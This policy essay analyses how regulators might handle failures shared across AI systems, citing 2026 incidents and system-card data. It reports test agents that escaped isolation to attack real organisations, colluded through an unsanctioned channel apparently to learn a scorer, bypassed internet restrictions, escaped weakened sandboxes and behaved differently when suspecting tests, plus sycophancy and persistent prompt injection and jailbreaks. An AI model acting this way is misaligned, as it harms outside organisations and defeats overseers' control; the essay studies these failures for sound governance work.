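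The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) grounded the 737 MAX in the United States under separate emergency powers, though it is often taken for an airworthiness directive too. The difference matters here because the FAA stopped the whole class while claiming to know very little. The order, reproduced in *FAA emergency order grounding 737 MAX planes*, cited new evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking, which showed similarities between the crashes that warranted further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause".

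Returning the aircraft to service required much more. The FAA reviewed the automated flight control system for 20 months before its administrator, on 18 November 2020, signed the order for the aircraft's return. A new directive, which replaced the one from 2018, required new flight control software, new display software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test, revised crew procedures and a test flight (FAA, 2020). The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required operators of the existing US fleet to complete the corrective action before flying the aircraft again, and to meet other requirements such as new pilot training.

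Requiring less evidence to ground an aircraft model than to let it fly again seems right when an accident can kill everyone on board. It is also easier when the class is small. The FAA could limit its order to two models, and most passengers could travel on other aircraft. Stopping every AI agent would leave users with no similar substitute, so an authority would have to define the class far more narrowly or be far more certain that a stop was needed.

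### Test agents that reached real organisations

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

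Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names two of the models as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The third was an internal model. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

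The common cause could be the test setups, the models, a contractor shared by several developers, or something else. Anthropic described the evaluations as misconfigured, which mainly points to the test setups. OpenAI's agents should also have been isolated. If the isolation had worked in either case, the agents could not have reached anyone outside.

But a faulty setup explains only why the agents could get out, not why they attacked. The best evidence on that question comes from a test that used the same setup for two models. The UK AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to catch dangerous activity) switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside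 its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup cannot explain a more than fourfold difference, although rates from a simulation without the classifiers are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

A later incident also counts against blaming evaluations alone. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Because this happened during training, a misconfigured evaluation could not have caused it.

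A contractor that set up tests for several developers could have repeated one mistake in all of them. If so, its other clients should check their tests even if their models have behaved well so far. But a contractor's mistake would not explain the results in the British simulation, and it would be an odd explanation for a training run. An investigator would need to compare the contractor's configurations with those of tests that developers ran themselves to find out how much the contractor contributed.

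The criterion of one failure mode per fix probably gives two failure modes here. Reliable isolation would have kept the July agents and Anthropic's models away from real organisations, whatever they tried to do. Isolation would not help a customer whose agent needs the internet for its work and goes beyond its instructions. In that case, the developer has to change the model or limit what it can do.

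### One company or the whole class

The companies' own responses were the strictest, but each covered only one developer. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

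After the September incident, OpenAI went further and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) connects the pause with earlier incidents in which agents probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

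Three other responses cover several developers. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

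On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

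The third is a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

| Response | Who it covers | Closest option |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses, August and September | OpenAI | Stop, for one developer |
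| Halted evaluations and riskier training | Anthropic | Restrict |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | one OpenAI release | Stop, for one release |
| FTC inquiry | several developers | Proceed while the agency investigates |
| White House accord | six signatories | Proceed, with promised safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Proceed, with promised safeguards |

None of these measures stopped or restricted the class. The FTC may yet order something, and an auditor or embedded evaluator may find a fault that a company missed, but neither is a safeguard against the next escape until somebody has the job of acting on the findings. The companies' pauses took effect at once, and a company knows its own systems well enough to choose the right thing to pause. But each company decides when its pause ends, and its competitors can keep working in the meantime. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg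 Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive cites his company's own delay while implying that the industry need not slow down. That position is reasonable if the failure is peculiar to certain companies' models, but not if the common cause lies in methods that all the companies use.

An authority could have followed the model of the airworthiness directive without suspending every agent. It could have required all developers to stop cyber evaluations of agents until someone independent of the test team had confirmed that no agent could reach an outside network. The class would have been easy to define, since a developer knows when it is running such a test, and the remedy would have applied regardless of the models' characteristics. The requirement would not have covered agents that customers were using, which would still have needed individual review.

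### Explaining the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These safeguards were a serious response to a known danger. A River Bend explanation would have addressed whether they were enough for the failure that was still unresolved, in which agents attack outsiders without being instructed to.

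OpenAI would have found it hard to claim the first consideration, that the problem is already solved for this system, because Astra did worse than its predecessor in the British simulation. To rely on its classifiers, OpenAI would have had to show results from the same test with the classifiers switched on.

The second fails almost by definition. A reactor takes years to build after its permit, but a model is in use on the day of its release, so there is no time to find a solution before then. A developer could make time by first releasing the model without tools, or only to customers who keep it off the internet.

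OpenAI could not have relied on the third either, because an agent can attack someone in its first session. But one part of it suits AI better than reactors, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access within hours if something goes wrong, whereas a utility with an idle plant still has to pay for it. Developers of openly downloadable models cannot cut off access this way, since they cannot recall the copies.

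The explanation of the temporary safeguards would have to be specific. Refusing dangerous requests protects against users who ask for an attack, but in July the agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. A safeguard against that has to examine what the agent does or prevent it from reaching other organisations. The developer would also have to say how quickly it would notice an escape. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

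Somebody would then have to check the explanation, and the NRC's boards show why it isn't enough for an explanation to be plausible. The embedded evaluators could do better if they were allowed to repeat the developer's tests, publish their disagreements, and delay a release when one of these questions is unanswered.

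## Do shared failures persist from one release to the next?

A general rule is worth writing only if the failure it addresses still exists when the rule takes effect. Developers may release a dozen models while officials are drafting the rule, and one of them may fix the problem. Regulators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The choice is easier if regulators have some idea of how long the failure will last.

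### A simple calculation

Suppose that a failure survives each new release with probability p, and that n releases come out before the rule applies. If surviving one release makes no difference to surviving the next, the chance that the failure is still there is

p^n

If the rule takes 24 months and a new release appears every two months, n is 12. A two-month interval is realistic for at least one developer, because Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4.5 between November 2025 and September 2026. The 24 months are only an illustration. Rules can take much longer, and the table also includes one that takes five years.

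| Chance of surviving one release (p) | Still there after 24 months (n = 12) | Still there after five years (n = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 74% |

One can also read p^n as the share of systems in a class that will still have the failure. With the invented costs used earlier, a rule broke even after 100 reviews. If 300 systems come up for review once the rule applies and p is 0.9, about 85 of them will still have the failure, and the rule will lose money. If p is 0.99, about 266 will still have it, and the rule will save money.

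The calculation assumes that a failure is present or absent, that it never comes back, and that p is the same for every failure and every release. The most doubtful assumption is that survival is independent from release to release. Suppose half of all shared failures have a cause that no release removes, so their p is 1, and the other half have a p of 0.8. The average p is still 0.9, but 53% of the failures remain after 12 releases, compared with 28% if p is 0.9 for every failure.

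Failures that are easy to fix disappear early, so the ones that remain are harder to fix. In this example, a failure that has already lasted six releases has an 81% chance of lasting another 12. A regulator can therefore use a failure's age to help estimate whether it will persist, if someone has measured the failure the same way in each release.

### Prompt injection in successive releases

The longest record for prompt injection comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of each new model. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that Anthropic published attack success rates for each kind of use of Opus 4.6, while OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3. So most of what outsiders know about whether prompt injection persists across releases comes from Anthropic's own tests of its models.

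A higher attack success rate in a newer release may partly reflect a stronger attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. In May 2026, the figure for Opus 4.8 was 7.03%. The two companies had trained a stronger version of Shade because the earlier one had stopped finding successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier system cards.

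A lower failure rate in a later release may also reflect a change in the test rather than an improvement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a failure rate of 63% after 100 attempts for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, while Anthropic reports 9.6% for Opus 4.8 on the benchmark of the same name. But the November card for Opus 4.5 has two versions of that benchmark, one of which includes direct attacks by the user, and the May card for Opus 4.8 covers only attacks hidden in outside text.

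The cards of May and July 2026 are a better basis for comparison. Both contain the same results for Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic used the same attacks and tasks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against three successive Opus models, with extended thinking on and without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
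|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 0.46% | 40.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

The failure persisted through both releases and did not shrink steadily. Computer use became about 15 times as vulnerable from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and then recovered. In the same browsing test, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against the later Mythos 5. Some of these changes may be deliberate. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 a better trade-off than Opus 4.7 because it was less likely to mistake harmless text for an attack.

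The improvement in Opus 5 may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic and Gray Swan trained the coding attacker against older models, and professional testers designed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7. A newer model may resist attacks designed for its predecessor but still be vulnerable to ones made for it.

Another test, covering more than one developer, uses 1,130 attacks from a further round of Gray Swan's public competition, all of which had worked across many of the target models. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but hardly changed from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (20.8%) to GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%). Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as the public gets them, so its rivals had no obvious disadvantage, but a company's comparison of itself with its competitors still deserves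 some caution. Attacks can evidently transfer to later releases as well as between developers.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

### What nine survivals prove

Across these sources, at least some attacks worked against each of ten Claude models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5, so the failure has survived all nine steps from one model to the next. This is not strong evidence that p is high, because a run of nine survivals would still happen about 5% of the time if p were only 0.72. A failure with that p would have a 2% chance of lasting 12 releases. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.9 would take 29 survivals in a row. Showing that it is at least 0.99 would take 299, or about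 50 years at one release every two months.

Pooling releases from several developers would give more release-to-release steps, but they would not be independent, because developers copy each other's methods. So the record alone can't justify a rule that takes two years to write. A better argument is that prompt injection works because models read instructions and data in one stream, and none of these releases is known to have changed that. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

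The Decoder's more hopeful title refers to a result for Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own product. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. One safeguard inspects incoming text for planted instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, so the model still had the failure even though the full system passed the test. Zero out of 129 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, and with a higher rate against attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

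Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios, far more than for Opus 5. With auto mode, attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios for either model. Because the safeguards worked for two such different models, a requirement on the software around the model is less likely to need rewriting after each release than one on how often attacks succeed against the model alone.

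### Safeguards against misuse

Jailbreaks have also persisted, but they now take much longer to find. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase of about 40-fold between model generations. The testers still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

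The p^n calculation counts this failure only as having survived. But the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours matters a lot for the public, because many people willing to try for 10 minutes would give up long before 7 hours. The times also depend on the testers, who presumably learn from each model they break, so the safeguards may have improved by more than the times indicate.

The time testers need also varies with which requests a developer has chosen to guard against. They needed five hours for one category of dangerous request and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, not to greater intelligence, and a model's general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A regulator should therefore not expect a more capable release to solve the problem by itself.

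The AI Security Institute has evaluated over 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its record is larger and more independent than Anthropic's, but the institute has mostly shared its results with governments and AI companies, so outsiders cannot follow most developers' models from one release to the next.

### Flattery in one release and in many

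On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

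OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users more within days, before a regulator could have written a rule against it. But the withdrawal only returned GPT-4o to its earlier level of flattery, and other assistants flattered users too.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found flattery in five assistants from three companies. They traced it partly to the human ratings that developers use in training, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them over a correct one.

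Two studies from 2025 suggest that the trait persisted. For *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The assistants changed their answers 58% of the time, with little difference between the best (57%) and the worst (62%). About three quarters of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, so the 58% figure overstates the problem. The real failure, abandoning a right answer for a wrong one, occurred in 15% of all cases.

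Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The size of this gap depends on which people the models are compared with, because strangers may judge more harshly than friends. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that removes flattery may therefore lose customers, which helps explain why the trait lasts.

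Sycophancy persisted in 2026, at least in Anthropic's models. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release reported mild sycophancy. When users insisted on a claim that Opus 5 could identify as false, it gave in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, but less often than Anthropic's other recent models.

By the one-fix criterion, GPT-4o's excessive flattery and the milder flattery of many assistants are separate failure modes. OpenAI fixed the first by withdrawing an update. To address the second, developers need to change how they use people's ratings, or at least test for flattery before each release. A general rule could require such a test.

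### Failures that went away

Some shared failures have disappeared, in the clearest case because of a change in design. Early in 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings, several of them internet usernames, that made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely. When asked to repeat one, a model might output a different word or insult the user. Each string had its own token in the vocabulary the models shared, but apparently appeared very rarely in their training data. OpenAI's later models used a new vocabulary without those tokens.

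The fix worked completely for those particular strings, but the same type of failure persisted. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo found poorly trained tokens in many other models, each with its own list. A rule requiring developers to check their vocabularies would still have been useful, unlike a ban on the original strings, which would have been obsolete almost at once.

New training can also remove a failure, though perhaps only temporarily, and the p^n calculation does not account for failures that return. In 2025, some Claude models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. Anthropic believes it reduced this habit in Opus 4.5 by removing parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged it. The habit became more common again in later models, then less common in Opus 5 for reasons Anthropic could not explain.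 According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 then voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested also makes an encouraging result from 2026 harder to interpret. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment and counted how often they went outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Training may well have reduced this behaviour, but a model that suspects a test may also behave better during it than in real use. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic itself thinks this suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict.

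Sometimes a failure persists after the existing test stops detecting it. Opus 4.8 had a near-zero failure rate on Anthropic's earlier browsing test, so Anthropic brought in professional attackers, whose new attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts. Opus 4.8 was also the company's first model with a 0% rate of misreporting flawed results in one evaluation. Two months later, people trying out Opus 5 complained that it made unsupported claims, sometimes based on data it had made up. These complaints don't measure the same thing as the evaluation, but they are a reason not to conclude from one perfect score that a failure is gone.

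Faults found in only one release are usually the quickest to fix. In June 2026, Anthropic found that a new model gave worse answers than before in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and planned to address it when training later models.

It is hard to find an AI failure that a legal rule has eliminated, partly because few such rules have been in force for long. Even a reliable technical fix may not eliminate a failure. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection where programmers use them, but SQL injection still ranked third on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Prompt injection has no such fix, despite plenty of attention from developers.

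### Predicting persistence

The source of a shared failure seems to be the best predictor of whether it persists. A fault in one update or system prompt can be gone within days, while a failure caused by something all developers keep using, such as a single stream for instructions and data, should last until they replace it. The reasoning is strong and the prompt-injection record is consistent with it, but there are few other cases to check it against.

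Incentives also affect whether failures persist. Users like flattery and benchmarks reward guessing, so a developer that fixes either failure when its competitors don't may lose users or score lower. Business customers fear prompt injection, so developers have a reason to reduce it, and prompt injection rates fell for Claude models between the spring and summer of 2026. The evidence on incentives is weaker than the evidence on causes, because nobody has compared many failures with and without a commercial reason to fix them. The cases here also cover only failures that people happened to study, so any that disappeared unnoticed are missing.

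The value of p also depends on how one describes the failure. By 2026, Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in Gray Swan's older benchmark, and Anthropic stopped reporting it about a year after *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* described the competition behind it. So p was low if the failure is described as "these particular attacks work", but it has been 1 so far if the failure is described as "some planted instruction works". An authority can expect its rule to last longer if the rule describes the failure by its cause instead of listing examples.

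A better estimate of p would require a test that stays the same for years, with new attacks added alongside it, and results for every major developer's releases. The developers' own publications do not provide this. VentureBeat later found that the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta still differed too much for a quick comparison. The UK institute has tested enough models to begin such a series, but the companies would have to agree to let it publish the results by name.

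## Does an approval hold after the system changes?

An approval applies to the system that reviewers examined, but developers replace their systems quickly. Anthropic released a new Opus model about every two months between November 2025 and September 2026. A thorough review can take almost as long. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a serious risk. It also suggests that a developer looking for outside evaluators keep a public call open for 20 business days. Done one after the other, the two steps take at least eight weeks.

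If a regulator required all this before every release, each model would be delayed for about as long as it would later remain the newest. The delay could do harm. Opus 5 resisted instructions planted in web pages far better than Opus 4.8 did, so two more months of review would have left customers with the more vulnerable model during that time.

A single review at the start soon describes a version of the system that is no longer in use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a product's behaviour can change with no visible change to its own code, when a supplier updates the model or someone edits the documents that the model searches.

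Regulators have tried or proposed several compromises. They can set a threshold above which a change needs a new review, approve a list of changes in advance, let a new model rely on the assessment of a similar one, or examine the developer instead of each release.

### A threshold for change

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, explains what counts as one. The change must come after the system went on the market, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the first assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and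 takes over the provider's duties. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

CERRE applies the test to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are probably substantial. It is much less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only extends the software to all its vacancies, retrains it on the latest year of applications, or lowers the cut-off score through a settings page, or if a vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on these questions.

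The threshold for reassessing a changed system is partly circular. The European Commission's *Recital 128* calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, while the definition of "substantial modification" depends on whether the change does affect it. A provider often can't tell whether it does without testing accuracy, robustness and bias. It may therefore need much of the evidence for a new assessment to find out whether it needs one.

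Small changes can also add up. Suppose a provider treats a loss of two percentage points of accuracy as substantial, and each monthly update loses half a point. After a year the system has lost six points, although no single update crossed the threshold. Comparing each update with the last assessed version, instead of the previous update, would trigger a new assessment at the fourth update. CERRE suggests periodic checks for accumulated changes as a possible safeguard, but otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the project, and they would benefit from that reading. The reading is still reasonable, because a provider that faces a full assessment after every repair may put off repairs.

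Providers also influence the threshold for a substantial change. The more changes a provider foresees in its first assessment, the fewer will count as substantial later. Providers can use this to plan and test updates, but a careless one may describe them so broadly that almost any update would fit. Some updates may also reach users before anyone applies the threshold. Developers often give a random share of users a new version to compare it with the old one, and it is unclear whether EU law treats this as development or deployment.

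California and New York use a similar phrase for a lighter duty. Under California's SB 53, in the text reproduced by AGORA, a developer doesn't need approval to deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it must publish a transparency report before or when it does so. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part in them.

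The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to qualify. A large developer can therefore set a high threshold, but it must follow the framework it published. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish and justify the change within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also produce a report for a substantially modified model, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what threshold they use.

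New York's RAISE Act originally had no such report, but the amended version copies California's requirement (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It also leaves large developers to describe when a modification is big enough to report (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Unlike California's law, the Act lets a new state office make rules to implement it, and the office could perhaps set a common threshold (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Until there is a common threshold, two developers could make the same change and only one would report it.

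### Permission in advance

The FDA can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists what the maker intends to change.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results that a change must achieve.
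- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

When the FDA authorises a system with a plan for later modifications, a change that fits the plan and passes its tests can go to customers without a new application. Any other significant change needs the usual review. An early example of a system with such a plan is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart.

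A hypothetical plan for software that flags urgent chest scans lists one change, retraining on images from new makes of scanner. Under the protocol, the maker tests each retrained version on 2,000 scans not used in training. The version must catch at least 90% of urgent cases and must not do noticeably worse for any major group of patients. The impact assessment covers whether improving results on new scanners might worsen results on old ones. The FDA reviews this method once, and the maker supplies new evidence for every update.

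A maker can unintentionally defeat such a protocol by testing many retrained versions. Suppose a version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test scans after a few failures.

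By law, a company that seeks clearance by comparing its product with an existing device must use the version of that device that the FDA cleared, not one that its maker later changed under a plan. Small changes to one product therefore can't gradually lower the standard for its competitors.

The EU has a comparable exception. Changes in a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. CERRE uses a hospital example to show what such a plan can miss. One program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program, though unchanged, now receives scores outside the range it was tested on and may give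 warnings too late. A plan could reduce this danger by requiring the provider to warn users of connected systems before each update.

Plans for future changes suit products with a narrow task and a measurable result. A developer can't list every way further training might change a general-purpose model, and a company that builds on someone else's model doesn't control the updates. Such a company could still write a plan for switching versions if its supplier keeps the old version running long enough for the company to test the new one.

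### Reliance on a model already assessed

The EU code lets a developer reuse part of an earlier model's assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer". The new model is compared with a *safe reference model* separately for each systemic risk, so it could qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

An earlier model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

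- Either it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or the developer completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and gave the report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
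- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
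- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk has grown.

The developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement error. If the conditions hold, it does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

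Because the benchmark condition rules out clearly more capable models, a developer's next flagship will seldom qualify. The concession mainly helps smaller models and modest revisions. This is a sensible place to save effort, but the comparison is best at detecting new abilities and may miss new weaknesses. A quick capability test would not have revealed, for example, that Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable to prompt injection in computer use than Opus 4.7. The code also names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model could be similarly safe on all four and still be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

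Older reference models are another weak point. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the code, as long as the developer has no reason to think it unsafe. A mistake about that model's safety could carry over to every model compared with it.

The code also requires a developer to update the report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds can come from further training, new tools, more computing power during use, a change in how people use the model, or better methods of evaluation. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model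 will replace the model within a month, or the model is similarly safe for every risk identified.

A serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model" can be grounds for an update, even if that model belongs to a competitor. This trigger is particularly valuable for shared failures because few other rules make one developer's accident a reason to re-examine another developer's model. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, other signatories with comparable agents arguably had to ask whether their own safety cases still held. The trigger works only if companies disclose accidents in enough detail for others to recognise the same problem.

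### Reviewing the developer

An auditor who examines the company can avoid starting again with every release. Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent experts access to confidential information so that they can check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would look at computing hardware and management as well as models, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, as happened when the test agents attacked outside organisations in 2026.

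Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits. A year is a reasonable interval for examining how a company handles staff complaints or decides to delay a launch, because these practices probably change slowly. It is far too long for a model that the company replaces after two months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine governance and safety culture in depth periodically, hold extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring to detect changes in a model's behaviour or settings. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds.

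This last idea would help with individual reviews too. An approval might state that it is valid only while an assistant has no access to payments. The approval would then end when the owner connects a bank account, with no need to argue about whether the change was substantial.

How much the public could trust an audit depends on what the auditors see. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Companies that choose and pay their auditors also have some power over them, so Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

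A sound company can still release a faulty product. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI's staff had followed the company's testing process would have found nothing wrong with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery.

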